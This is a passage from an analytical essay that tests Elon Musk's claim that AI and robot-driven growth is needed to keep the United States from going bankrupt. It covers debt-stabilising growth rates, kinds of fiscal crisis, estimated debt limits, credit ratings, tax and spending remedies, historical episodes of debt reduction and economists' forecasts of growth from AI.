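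Swagel's figure is much higher. At the October conference, Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked him how fast the economy would have to grow to stabilize the debt. Swagel warned that he was doing the arithmetic on the fly, then said 7 to 8 percent in nominal terms, or 5 to 6 percent in real terms, with interest rates of 4 to 5 percent. He thought it "probably not plausible that growth alone will stabilize our fiscal trajectory", even with help from AI.

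Most of the gap between Swagel's estimate and the others comes from his assumptions. With interest rates of 4 and 5 percent and the primary deficit still at 2.6 percent, the worked example gives required nominal growth of 6.8 and 7.8 percent, almost exactly his range. Those interest rates are close to what the Treasury now pays on new long-term borrowing, while the average on its existing debt is about 3.5 percent. His estimate therefore seems to assume that the Treasury pays today's yields on all its debt and that growth does nothing to shrink the primary deficit. The lower estimates are probably better guides to the coming decade, because they allow for the extra revenue from growth. Even by those estimates, 3 percent growth would at best keep the debt ratio about where it is.

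The ratio held almost steady in fiscal 2026 with real growth well below 3 percent, which seems to support Bessent, but it held only because inflation was high. If inflation stayed at about 4 percent and real growth reached 3 percent, the ratio in the example would fall to about 99 percent. But investors would probably demand higher interest rates in response to the inflation.

Sustained growth of 3 percent would itself be unusual. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget counts only four such years in the past twenty, no two of them in a row. It estimates that total factor productivity would have to grow by about 2.5 percent a year for a decade to hold the debt-to-GDP ratio at 100 percent. That growth has averaged 1.0 percent a year over the past two decades, and it averaged 1.9 percent in the best ten years since the Second World War, 1959 to 1968.

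Kent Smetters, who runs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, warned that the government would have a credibility problem if it told the debt markets that growth would fix the debt and they saw no improvement a year later (Pringle, 2026, *Trump now plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt*). If lenders responded by demanding higher rates, each extra point on the average interest rate would add about a point to the growth needed to hold the debt ratio steady.

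## Whether the United States would go bankrupt without AI

Musk's argument also assumes that the country would go bankrupt without the growth and that no other remedy would prevent it.

### What bankruptcy means for a country

When a company goes bankrupt, a court stops its creditors from collecting, then either sells what the company owns or rewrites its debts. American law has similar procedures for people and cities, but none for the federal government or the states, despite Musk's remark that states can go bankrupt. No court can liquidate a country, and lenders who lose money on one can do little except refuse to lend again.

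The nearest equivalent to bankruptcy for a country is default, when its government misses a payment or makes its lenders accept less than it promised. Argentina defaulted on about $100 billion in 2001, much of it in dollars, which it could not create. The United States can create the dollars it owes, so it never has to default. Some countries that borrow in their own currency have still chosen to.

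If investors became reluctant to lend, the government would have several unpleasant options. It could miss payments on purpose, or by accident if Congress refused to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing. It could have the Fed create money, in which case lenders would be repaid in full, but in dollars that bought less. It could hold interest rates below inflation by capping bond yields and pushing banks to hold government debt, which economists call financial repression. It could raise taxes and cut spending abruptly. Or it could keep paying and let interest crowd out other spending.

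Gradual inflation would help less than people often assume. Alan Auerbach and William Gale, writing for Brookings, report CBO's estimate that if inflation and interest rates were both 0.1 percentage points higher for a decade, the debt ratio would be 0.5 points lower at the end. At that rate, an extra point of inflation every year, with interest rates rising to match, would lower the ratio by about 5 points, a quarter of the rise that CBO projects by 2036.

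### Six kinds of fiscal crisis

*What Would a Fiscal Crisis Look Like?*, published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget in January 2026, describes six kinds of crisis, several of which could happen together.

In a debt crisis, investors lose confidence in Treasury bonds and demand much higher rates. Existing bonds pay the old, lower rates, so their prices fall and the banks that own them weaken. A modest but rapid rise in rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank and three other banks in 2023. The federal government contained that episode, but in a debt crisis it would have to borrow the money for a rescue from investors who had started to doubt it.

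An inflation crisis starts when the government or the Fed tries to make the debt cheaper by creating money or keeping rates artificially low. Fear of such a policy can also start one, because businesses and lenders then raise prices and interest rates to account for the inflation they expect. In a currency crisis the dollar drops suddenly, imports cost more, and foreigners become less willing to lend. Britain went through one in 1976 and Iceland in 2008.

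In an austerity crisis, the measures meant to control the debt damage the economy. The Committee's example is a package of tax increases and spending cuts worth 5 percent of GDP, imposed all at once. If each dollar of austerity reduces output by a dollar, an economy that would have grown by 2 percent shrinks by 3 percent instead, and the lost tax revenue cancels some of the savings.

The Committee thinks a default crisis, the scenario closest to what Musk described, is very unlikely. But Moody's Analytics estimated in 2023 that even a default lasting a few weeks would cut output by 4 percent, eliminate 6 million jobs and reduce the stock market's value by a third.

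In a gradual crisis, debt slows income growth without reaching a breaking point. In 2025 CBO modeled a path on which debt approaches 250 percent of GDP by 2050 without a panic. Income per person ends up 8 percent lower than if the debt had stayed at 100 percent of GDP. Despite that large loss, Americans in 2050 would still be richer than they are now. The Committee's example is Japan, which has carried very high debt for decades without an acute crisis but has grown by only about 0.5 percent a year, partly because its workforce is shrinking.

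The Committee concludes that a major crisis is unlikely in the near term but that some form of crisis is "almost inevitable" without a change of course or of circumstances. This is good support for a weak version of Musk's second premise but poor support for the version he stated, because the Committee counts slow decline and sudden austerity as crises, and the Treasury keeps paying its debts in both. The Committee also thinks a change of course would work, and recommends gradually reducing deficits to about 3 percent of GDP.

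### How close the limit is

The best-known estimate of how much debt the country could carry comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Smetters and He (2026), in *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?*, put the outer limit at about 210 percent of GDP, roughly twice today's ratio. They expect the debt to reach that limit between 2045 and 2051, depending on how fast health care costs grow. If those costs grow as they have in the past, they estimate a 25 percent chance of reaching the limit within 14 years.

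Smetters and He simulate households that decide how much to save and how to divide their savings between government debt and private capital. As debt rises, households want a higher return for holding it, and they invest less in factories and equipment. Wages and output fall, which shrinks the tax base while the interest bill grows. Past some point, no additional tax on wages would raise enough to pay the interest. Stopping the debt at that limit would require a permanent extra tax of about 15 percent on all wages, which would raise more than today's payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance.

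These feedbacks explain why Smetters and He project faster debt growth than CBO does. CBO's baseline puts debt at 175 percent of GDP in 2056. In the scenario that starts from CBO's debt projections, Smetters and He find that debt reaches 210 percent of GDP in 2051.

The 210 percent figure is approximate. Smetters and He impose it as a cap because many of their simulated economies become unstable above it, but they acknowledge that some could sustain more debt. They also define default broadly, to include failing to pay promised Social Security and Medicare benefits as well as Treasury debt, after adjusting for inflation. A government that reached the limit might therefore default by cutting pensions or letting prices rise, without ever missing a bond payment.

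Smetters and He make two assumptions that may make the limit look further away than it is: that investors will keep believing Congress will eventually act until action becomes impossible, and that today's asset prices are justified. In an earlier paper, *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?*, Gokhale and Smetters (2023) estimated that markets could bear no more than about 20 more years of projected deficits. Since then, the value of the capital that American households own has grown faster than GDP, which makes room for more debt. Smetters and He warn that the bursting of an AI bubble would reverse this. If AI disappointed investors, the country could lose both the growth Musk expects and some of its room to borrow.

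A crisis could also come well before the limit. Smetters and He draw on a theory by the economists Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe, which divides debt into three zones. When debt is low, the government will repay whatever happens, so lenders have no reason to panic. When it is very high, default is certain. In between, the government can pay as long as lenders keep replacing maturing bonds, but if enough of them stop because they expect a default, they cause one. Nobody knows where the middle zone begins for the United States.

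The case that the United States has more room to borrow rests largely on the Fed and the dollar. The kind of run Cole and Kehoe describe can happen only if the government cannot find another lender, and the Fed can always lend dollars. The Fed holds about 14 percent of the debt held by the public, down from 20 percent in 2016. Returning to 20 percent would mean buying almost $2 trillion of bonds. Central banks around the world also hold dollars as reserves, which adds to the demand for Treasury debt.

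Both advantages have limits. Large purchases by the Fed can add to inflation, which was already above its target in 2026. Foreigners' share of the debt has fallen from 44 to 33 percent since 2016. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that about half the debt now belongs to investors who respond strongly to interest rates, up from a third nine years earlier.

In 2020, when interest rates were very low, the economists Jason Furman and Lawrence Summers suggested keeping debt below 150 percent of GDP and real net interest below 2 percent of GDP. Real net interest is net interest minus the amount by which inflation reduces the real value of the debt. CBO's baseline passes the debt threshold in the late 2040s and the interest threshold by 2036. For 2036, CBO projects net interest of 4.6 percent of GDP and debt of 120 percent of GDP. Inflation of 2 percent would reduce the real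 value of that debt by 2.4 percent of GDP, leaving real net interest of about 2.2 percent of GDP.

The baseline includes no recessions after the next few years. Reason (2026) quotes the Committee's calculation that the last two recessions and their recoveries added a combined 65 percent of GDP to the debt. Another recession of average size would raise the debt in 2036 from 120 percent of GDP to about 150 percent.

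The central estimates put the limit two decades or more away, with a real but unmeasurable chance of trouble sooner. Musk expects growth from AI by the middle of 2027. If he is right about the timing, AI would arrive long before the debt reaches the limit in most of these models, and it could still arrive in time if it took fifteen years longer than he expects.

### What rating agencies and investors have done

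Credit ratings measure the risk that a borrower will fail to pay in full and on time, so they are directly relevant to bankruptcy in Musk's sense. Moody's removed the country's last top rating on 16 May 2025, cutting it from Aaa to Aa1, one step on a 21-step scale (Fortune, 2025). S&P had made the same cut in 2011 and Fitch in 2023.

In 2026 all three major rating agencies left the US credit rating one step below the top, with a stable outlook. S&P expected economic growth and tariff revenue to steady the deficit, according to Mackenzie (2026), in *S&P keeps U.S. sovereign rating at AA+ with stable outlook*. Fitch cited the dollar's reserve status but forecast that the United States would have the largest deficit of any country it rates in the AA range, according to The Standard's *Fitch keeps United States at AA cites economic resilience amid fiscal risks* (2026).

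Moody's explained its reasoning in most detail after a review in November, which the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı covered in *Moody's ABD'ye yönelik periyodik incelemesini tamamladı*. Moody's scores the economy's strength at aaa, the highest grade, and the government's fiscal strength at ba2, which would be a junk rating on a bond. It expects interest to take about 29 percent of federal revenue by 2036. The overall rating stays high because Moody's thinks the size of the economy, the dollar and the country's institutions make up for the weak budget.

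The rating agencies worry more about politics than about the country's ability to pay. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Fitch changed its outlook for North America to "deteriorating", according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fitch*. Fitch cited the greater risk of government shutdowns and a standoff over the debt limit. Moody's expects Congress to raise or suspend the limit in time, after long negotiations.

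Investors are also still buying Treasury debt. At an auction of three-year notes in November 2026, they bid for 2.53 times the amount on offer, slightly down from 2.62 in October, and accepted a lower yield than the month before, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Three-Year Note Yield Falls to 4.627% at Auction* (2026). One auction of short-dated notes is weak evidence of confidence over the next thirty years. Bessent warned lawmakers in 2025 that the debt would be unsustainable "when and if the markets were to rebel", according to the Lewistown Sentinel's *Researchers put a number on how much debt US can carry* (2026).

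### Taxes and spending cuts that would be enough

In the worked example, cutting the primary deficit by about 2 percent of GDP, or roughly $700 billion a year, holds the debt ratio steady if the economy grows at the rate CBO projects. Auerbach and Gale get almost the same figure from a full thirty-year projection. They estimate that permanent tax increases or spending cuts of 2.33 percent of GDP, about $707 billion in today's economy, starting in 2027, would return the ratio to its current 99 percent in 2056.

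The amount depends on the goal, the starting date and what Congress does in the meantime. "Current policy" in the table assumes that Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services.

| Goal for the debt ratio in 2056 | Current law, starting 2027 | Current law, starting 2032 | Current policy, starting 2027 | Current policy, starting 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of GDP | 2.33% of GDP | 2.82% | 3.43% | 4.14% |
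| 150% of GDP | 0.77% | 0.93% | 1.87% | 2.26% |

At today's prices, the range for the stricter goal is about $700 billion to $1.26 trillion a year. These estimates include revenue from tariffs that the Supreme Court has since struck down. Auerbach and Gale calculate that losing half the expected tariff revenue would add a little under half a percent of GDP to the primary deficit.

*Democrats Have Options to Meet Fiscal Goals* (Shuppy and Moller, 2026), a plan from the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes reducing the deficit to 3 percent of GDP within a decade, which takes about $10 trillion in savings. Repealing the parts of Trump's 2025 tax law that mainly benefit wealthy households would provide 34 percent of that. Making Social Security's retirement fund solvent, through an unspecified mix of taxes and benefit changes, would provide 57 percent. Shuppy and Moller attribute another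 15 percent to faster growth due to AI.

The plan relies partly on AI, so it is slightly awkward evidence that the country can do without AI. But the other two measures still save about $9 trillion, or 2.3 percent of GDP. By Shuppy and Moller's rule of thumb, that would leave the debt ratio close to 100 percent in 2036, instead of the 124 percent they project.

Tax increases alone could also be large enough. TaxProf Blog's *Can Taxes Alone Fix Long-Term Deficits?* (2026) reproduces a list of options by Jessica Riedl, a budget analyst at Brookings. Applying the Social Security payroll tax to all wages would raise 0.89 percent of GDP. Returning the corporate tax rate to 35 percent would raise 0.53 percent, as would repealing the 2025 tax cuts for families earning over $400,000. Limiting the tax break for employer health insurance would raise 0.43 percent. These add up to about 2.4 percent of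 GDP, but the true total would be lower because the taxes would fall partly on the same income and discourage some of it.

Conservatives who rule out tax increases would have to cut spending other than interest by 12 percent, according to Auerbach and Gale, or by 20 percent if they spared Social Security and Medicare. The free-market Mercatus Center's *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s* argues that cuts need not hurt the economy, since growth averaged 4 percent in the second half of the 1990s while spending fell relative to GDP. However, a boom may have hidden the harm from those cuts, and the largest cuts were to defense, which Trump wants to expand.

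The Penn Wharton Budget Model has also published three packages of tax and spending changes. Knowledge at Wharton reported that they would hold the debt to between 95 and 150 percent of GDP in 2050, compared with the 190 percent projected without them, while raising GDP and wages. The estimates are based on a 2024 start, so the same measures would now achieve less.

The country also has room to raise taxes. Federal, state and local taxes came to 25.2 percent of GDP in 2023, compared with an average of 33.9 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Eichengreen points out in *Deficits and Debt in the Lens of History* that reaching that average would more than eliminate the federal deficit, including interest. Americans may not want European levels of taxation, but the gap is several times the increase needed to stabilize the debt.

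### How the debt ratio fell after 1946 and in the 1990s

The United States has lowered its debt ratio twice since the Second World War. The ratio fell from 106 percent in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974, and people often credit economic growth for the decline. Growth averaged more than 4 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s.

Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, tested that explanation by recalculating the debt year by year. They kept GDP as it was but removed the effects of primary surpluses, which averaged 1.1 percent of GDP, and of artificially cheap borrowing. Until 1951 the Fed capped interest rates, at 0.375 percent on Treasury bills and 2.5 percent on 30-year bonds, while inflation averaged about 7 percent in the postwar years of the cap. Later, borrowing was cheap because inflation was repeatedly higher than lenders had expected.

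Without the surpluses and the cheap borrowing, the ratio would have fallen only to 74 percent. Of the actual 83-point fall, growth above normal interest rates accounts for 32 points, the cap and surprise inflation for 28, and primary surpluses for 17. The remaining 6 points come from the interaction between surpluses and low rates.

This result is evidence against relying on ordinary growth to solve the debt problem. It is weaker evidence against Musk's forecast, because growth of 10 percent would exceed normal interest rates by far more than growth of 4 percent did, unless rates rose too. It also shows that policy can greatly reduce the debt burden, although some of those policies would be hard to repeat. Investors now watch for inflation, and the debt matures sooner than it did then, so surprise inflation would erode less of it.

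Debt fell less in the 1990s, from 48 percent of GDP in early 1994 to 31 percent in 2001. The budget went from a deficit of 4.5 percent of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of 2.3 percent in 2000, and the government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001. Riedl (2026), in *How Did The Budget Get Balanced In The Late 1990s?*, attributes about 60 percent of that improvement to the economy, especially taxes on stock-market gains. Defense cuts after the Cold War account for about a quarter, and President Clinton's 1993 tax increases for a tenth.

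Schick (2000) argued in *A Surplus, If We Can Keep It* that decisions in Washington had done as much as the economy to end the deficit. Shuppy and Moller calculate that legislation saved 2.9 percent of GDP over the decade, more than the country needs to save today.

The 1990s are the best precedent for Musk's argument. New digital technology raised productivity growth from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, and the resulting boom helped balance the budget by increasing tax revenue. Interest rates on the debt were too high for growth alone to shrink the debt relative to GDP, so the government still needed primary surpluses. After the stock bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq index fell by 77 percent, much of the extra revenue disappeared, and deficits returned in 2002.

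Eichengreen doubts that either episode could happen again. The Fed no longer caps rates for the Treasury, growth is slower, and military threats rule out another large cut in defense spending. Like Musk, he settles on a remedy by eliminating the alternatives, but his is higher taxes.

### Whether Congress would act

Musk could reply that a remedy is useless if Congress will never adopt it. This argument is much stronger than claiming that no remedy exists, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Auerbach and Gale cite research showing that from 1984 to 2003 Congress responded to rising deficits by passing laws that reversed a significant share of the increase. Over the next twenty years it stopped doing so entirely, even as the debt grew. Moody's gave the same reason for its downgrade, blaming successive administrations and Congress for failing to agree on measures to reverse the trend,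 according to The Bond Buyer's *U.S. downgraded to Aa1 by Moody's*. Republican Senator Steve Daines told a panel in 2026 that he feared Congress "lacks the will to ever do anything" about it, the Lewistown Sentinel reported.

Eichengreen and Serkan Arslanalp studied countries that had substantially reduced high debts since 1973. Apart from fast growth, the most reliable predictor of success was low political polarization, and by most measures the United States is now the most polarized country in the OECD.

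But the claim that Congress will not act is a forecast about politicians over several decades, and it cannot justify anything close to Musk's "1000%" certainty. Clinton's 1993 budget passed without a single Republican vote, so a party that controls the government can reduce the deficit alone. That law was expected to save $433 billion over five years, a little over 1 percent of GDP a year, which is about half of what the country needs now. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Budgets & Projections* page notes that senators from both parties have also introduced a resolution to set a deficit target of 3 percent of GDP, although they can support a target without agreeing to any spending cuts or tax increases.

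Congress also tends to act when it runs out of time. It reformed Social Security in 1983, when the program's trust fund was almost empty, and CBO expects the retirement fund to run out again in 2032. Lawmakers could avoid reform by borrowing to pay benefits, but if they kept doing that, rising interest rates would eventually make borrowing more painful than raising taxes. The likely result is a late and severe adjustment, like the 15 percent wage tax that Smetters and He calculate, which would be a serious failure of government but not bankruptcy.

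The reply also creates a problem for the rest of Musk's argument. If Congress will never restrain borrowing, it may spend an AI windfall too, and it would be unlikely to pass lasting spending cuts to buy time. On the windfall, Musk can answer that growth raises revenue under existing tax law, without an unpopular vote, and Congress would only have to leave enough of the money alone. It did so for a few years in the late 1990s, before the tax cuts and military spending of the following decade.

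## How much growth AI and robots are expected to bring

In the interview with Patel, Musk agreed that AI and robots would bring double-digit growth within years, and in an earlier post on X he predicted it would arrive between late December 2026 and late June 2027. Even half that growth would stop the debt ratio from rising if interest rates stayed where they are. Most economists who have published estimates expect far less growth than Musk does. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens to an economy when machines can do most of its work but not all.

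### Robots, chips and electricity

Musk expects growth in the physical economy to come from robots that build robots, with each batch helping to make the next one larger and cheaper. He thinks the third version of Optimus is good enough to produce at about a million units a year, and that Tesla would want a fourth version before going to 10 million. Grok would manage the robots. If asked to build a factory, it would assign them the tasks.

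Patel said Tesla can't train its robots the way it trains its driving software, which learns from millions of customers' cars, because customers won't put robots that don't yet work into their homes and factories. Musk called this an important limitation. His answer is an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 30,000 robots practice different tasks, alongside millions of simulated ones. Tesla would use the real robots to correct the simulation.

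Musk expects AI in data centers to be limited by electricity over the next year and by chips over the next three or four years. He estimates that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, allowing for networking, cooling on the hottest day and generators that are out of service. He said gas turbines are sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. A new chip factory takes about five years to reach high-volume production.

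Musk proposes to get around the power shortage with orbital data centers. He expects them to become the cheapest option between August 2028 and February 2029, more than a year after the double-digit economic growth predicted in his post on X. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects both the timetable and the premise. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he argues that flat electricity output is a policy choice that the country could reverse. If he is right, the orbital plan is less necessary, but Musk's growth forecast faces one less obstacle.

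Robots avoid part of the power problem because they can charge at night. Musk says the United States can generate over 1,000 gigawatts at peak but uses about 500 on average, which leaves a lot of capacity idle at night.

### Why replacing labor could speed up growth

Economists usually treat output as the product of labor, technology and capital, which means machines, buildings and anything else productive besides people. Adding capital without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, notes that a third hammer is less useful than the first two because people have only two hands. If capital earns a third of national income, 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 3 percent.

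Suppose instead that machines could do everything workers do. Ten percent more machines would then be 10 percent more workers too, and output would rise by 10 percent. The economy could build its own workforce, and its growth would depend on how much of its output it put into building:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

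The figures that *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for today's economy give a rough example. Capital is worth about two and a half years of output, so for every $100 of capital, the economy produces $40 of output a year. It invests 20 percent of that output, or $8, of which $5 replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining $3 increases the stock of machines by 3 percent. With full automation, output would also grow by 3 percent.

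| Yearly output per $100 of machines | Growth with 20% reinvested | Growth with 40% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 3% | 11% |
| $100 | 15% | 35% |

Full automation would produce double-digit growth only if the economy also invested about twice as much of its income or made machines that earn back their cost much faster. Both are plausible. A robot that works day and night could pay for itself quickly, and high returns would attract investment. Better technology would also raise output per dollar of machines, and Trammell points out that each advance could therefore raise the growth rate permanently. In today's economy, an advance raises the level of output, but growth then returns to its earlier rate.

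The most detailed case for still faster growth uses the government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The tables can be used to estimate roughly how long the economy would need to duplicate its own equipment if labor were free. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time for physical output at about a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about this research, gives the same figure even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Doubling every year is 100 percent annual growth, the triple-digit rate Musk thinks possible in about five years.

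The calculation starts from AI that can already do all cognitive work, and the AI Frontiers article calls building the machinery for physical work "relatively straightforward". But Musk, who is trying to build such machinery, says the hand alone is harder than the rest of the robot. Trammell makes no claim about when full automation will come. He argues that growth in rich economies would have accelerated long ago if machines could already substitute for labor, but it has been fairly steady for centuries. We can therefore learn little from past growth about a fully automated economy, and it gives no sign that one is close.

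### Why a few slow tasks could hold growth down

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, accepts that AI will keep improving quickly but expects its economic effects to take decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls the slow tasks weak links and expects that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on his essay.

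Jones and Tonetti turn the idea into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*)) raised to the power *σ* / (1 − *σ*)

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is zero, no substitution is possible. When it is one or above, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite.

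| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and put the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work at 18 percent. At that elasticity, making the same tasks only ten times as productive would bring almost the whole gain, because the other two-thirds of the economy would already be limiting output.

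A 19 percent gain from automating all office work, spread over ten years, would add about 1.75 percentage points a year to the 1.8 percent growth that CBO projects, just enough to hold the debt ratio steady. The formula keeps the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out whatever displaced office staff might produce elsewhere. Automating all cognitive work within ten years would be hard.

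Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up research and research leading to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Musk's claim that robots will improve exponentially in several ways at once resembles the faster case, but double-digit growth still arrives more than a decade later than he expects.

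Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) considers even the fast case too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. (The post gives the fast case as 13 percent by 2040, but the March draft has just under 10 percent.) Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

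Musk's reasoning is similar to Jones's weak-link argument. He told Patel that companies with people in the loop will lose to companies without them, and compared the people to spreadsheet cells that someone has to calculate by hand. A few slow cells delay the whole sheet, as weak links do in Jones's argument. Unlike Jones, Musk expects these bottlenecks to disappear soon. Yet the interview includes many that would be slow to remove, such as turbine blades, memory chips and the year a utility takes to study a new connection. A company that replaced its own staff with AI could still have to wait for all of these.

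The need to check AI's work could also limit growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, essential human oversight, would prevent runaway growth. Companies could drop the oversight, but they would then be trusting results that nobody has verified.

AI research may run into limits of this kind. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI has to become both cheaper to run and more capable for progress to keep accelerating. If it only gets cheaper, human researchers become the limit, and if it only gets more capable, the number of automated researchers stays fixed. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

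### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

Published forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth of 30 percent or more. Some give AI's contribution to growth and others give total growth, and the two kinds are labeled in the table.

| Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Counts the tasks AI can do profitably | AI adds about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth |
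| CBO | Budget baseline | AI adds about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the decade |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Economic model | AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 |
| OECD | AI exposure by country | AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed countries |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Median forecast | GDP grows 2.5% a year |
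| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | Median forecast | GDP grows 3.3% a year to 2029, and 3.5% in the late 2040s |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry case | Simulation | GDP growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040 |
| Anton Korinek, economist | Model of an economy after full automation | Productivity growth could exceed 18% a year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | Essay on fast AI progress | GDP growth could reach 30% a year by 2030 |

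The survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), also summarizes several of the other estimates. Most of the low ones come from listing the tasks AI can help with, estimating the saving on each, and multiplying by the tasks' share of the economy and the likely rate of adoption. Acemoglu's estimate is small because he judges most of the tasks exposed to AI to be of low value or beyond what AI can do reliably. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a similar method with more generous assumptions and get 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

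A calculation of this kind depends heavily on what AI can do at the time. Aghion and Bunel worked from an assessment of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. As of December 2026, AI models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score was about 5 percent when that tier launched in July 2025. Estimates from 2023 and 2024 leave out most of this progress, so they are probably too low.

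Karger and colleagues tried to separate AI's future capabilities from its effects on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast the economy as they expected it to be, then forecast it again for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

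In the slow scenario, AI can complete half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent. AI already looks close to the programming level the slow scenario sets for 2030, so 39 percent now seems too high. Robots are further from the level it sets for them, even though it requires only that they can unload dishwashers in some homes.

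Even in the scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expects GDP growth of only 3.3 percent up to 2029, about the rate that would hold the debt ratio steady. The AI specialists expect 5.3 percent by the late 2040s, and some of them forecast well over 10 percent. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagree mainly about how the economy would respond to very capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

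The economists most often explained their caution by saying that technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to noticeably raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population and shortages of chips and energy. These are good reasons to doubt a boom by 2027, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when machines that could outdo people at most tasks would have been available for almost twenty years. A median forecast of 3.5 percent for that period makes sense only if the remaining weak links are very hard to remove, or if governments and the public keep the machines out of many jobs. The economists were themselves unsure, and their median estimate of the growth rate that had a one in ten chance of being exceeded was 7 percent.

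*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses Aschenbrenner's 30 percent as the high end of its range of scenarios and Acemoglu's estimate as the low end. High forecasts are usually conditional on AI that can do nearly all human work. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, for example, give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if such AI is developed. Musk's prediction is more unusual for the timing of the boom than for its size.

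### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios (November 2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is unusually fast, but an annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose by a little over 1 percent in those three months, and real growth over fiscal 2026 was only about 2 percent.

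Some of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. The government revised the growth figure up to 4.3 percent partly because of consumer spending and business investment in building AI. A new data center counts toward GDP while it is being built, whether or not it later proves useful. If spending on data centers rises from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in a year, it adds as much as one percentage point to growth, minus the value of imported chips and equipment. If spending then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing.

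Growth from using AI should show up in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is a respectable rate, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth had not sped up as AI improved. Most of the surveyed economists would have predicted a delay, and a later jump is still possible, but there is very little time left for one before Musk's deadline of June 2027.

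### Optimus in December 2026

Robots will not contribute much by then either. The Optimus line has only just opened, and Tesla has given no output figure for it. Musk does not expect large-scale production or deliveries to other companies before late 2027, so any useful work the robots do until then will be inside Tesla.

The line's planned capacity is a million robots a year, and even that many would raise national output only modestly. A robot that never stopped would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so a million of them would equal about 4.2 million workers, or 2.5 percent of the roughly 167 million Americans in the labor force. Since labor earns about two-thirds of national income, they would raise output by at most about 1.7 percent. This estimate assumes that every robot can do any job as fast as a person and never stops for charging or repair. Musk's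 own guess for the third version is much lower, at 10 to 20 percent of factory work or maybe more.

At 10 million robots a year, the same arithmetic gives about 17 percent, which would be the boom Musk describes. But he thinks building that many would take a fourth version of Optimus, and he gave no date for it.

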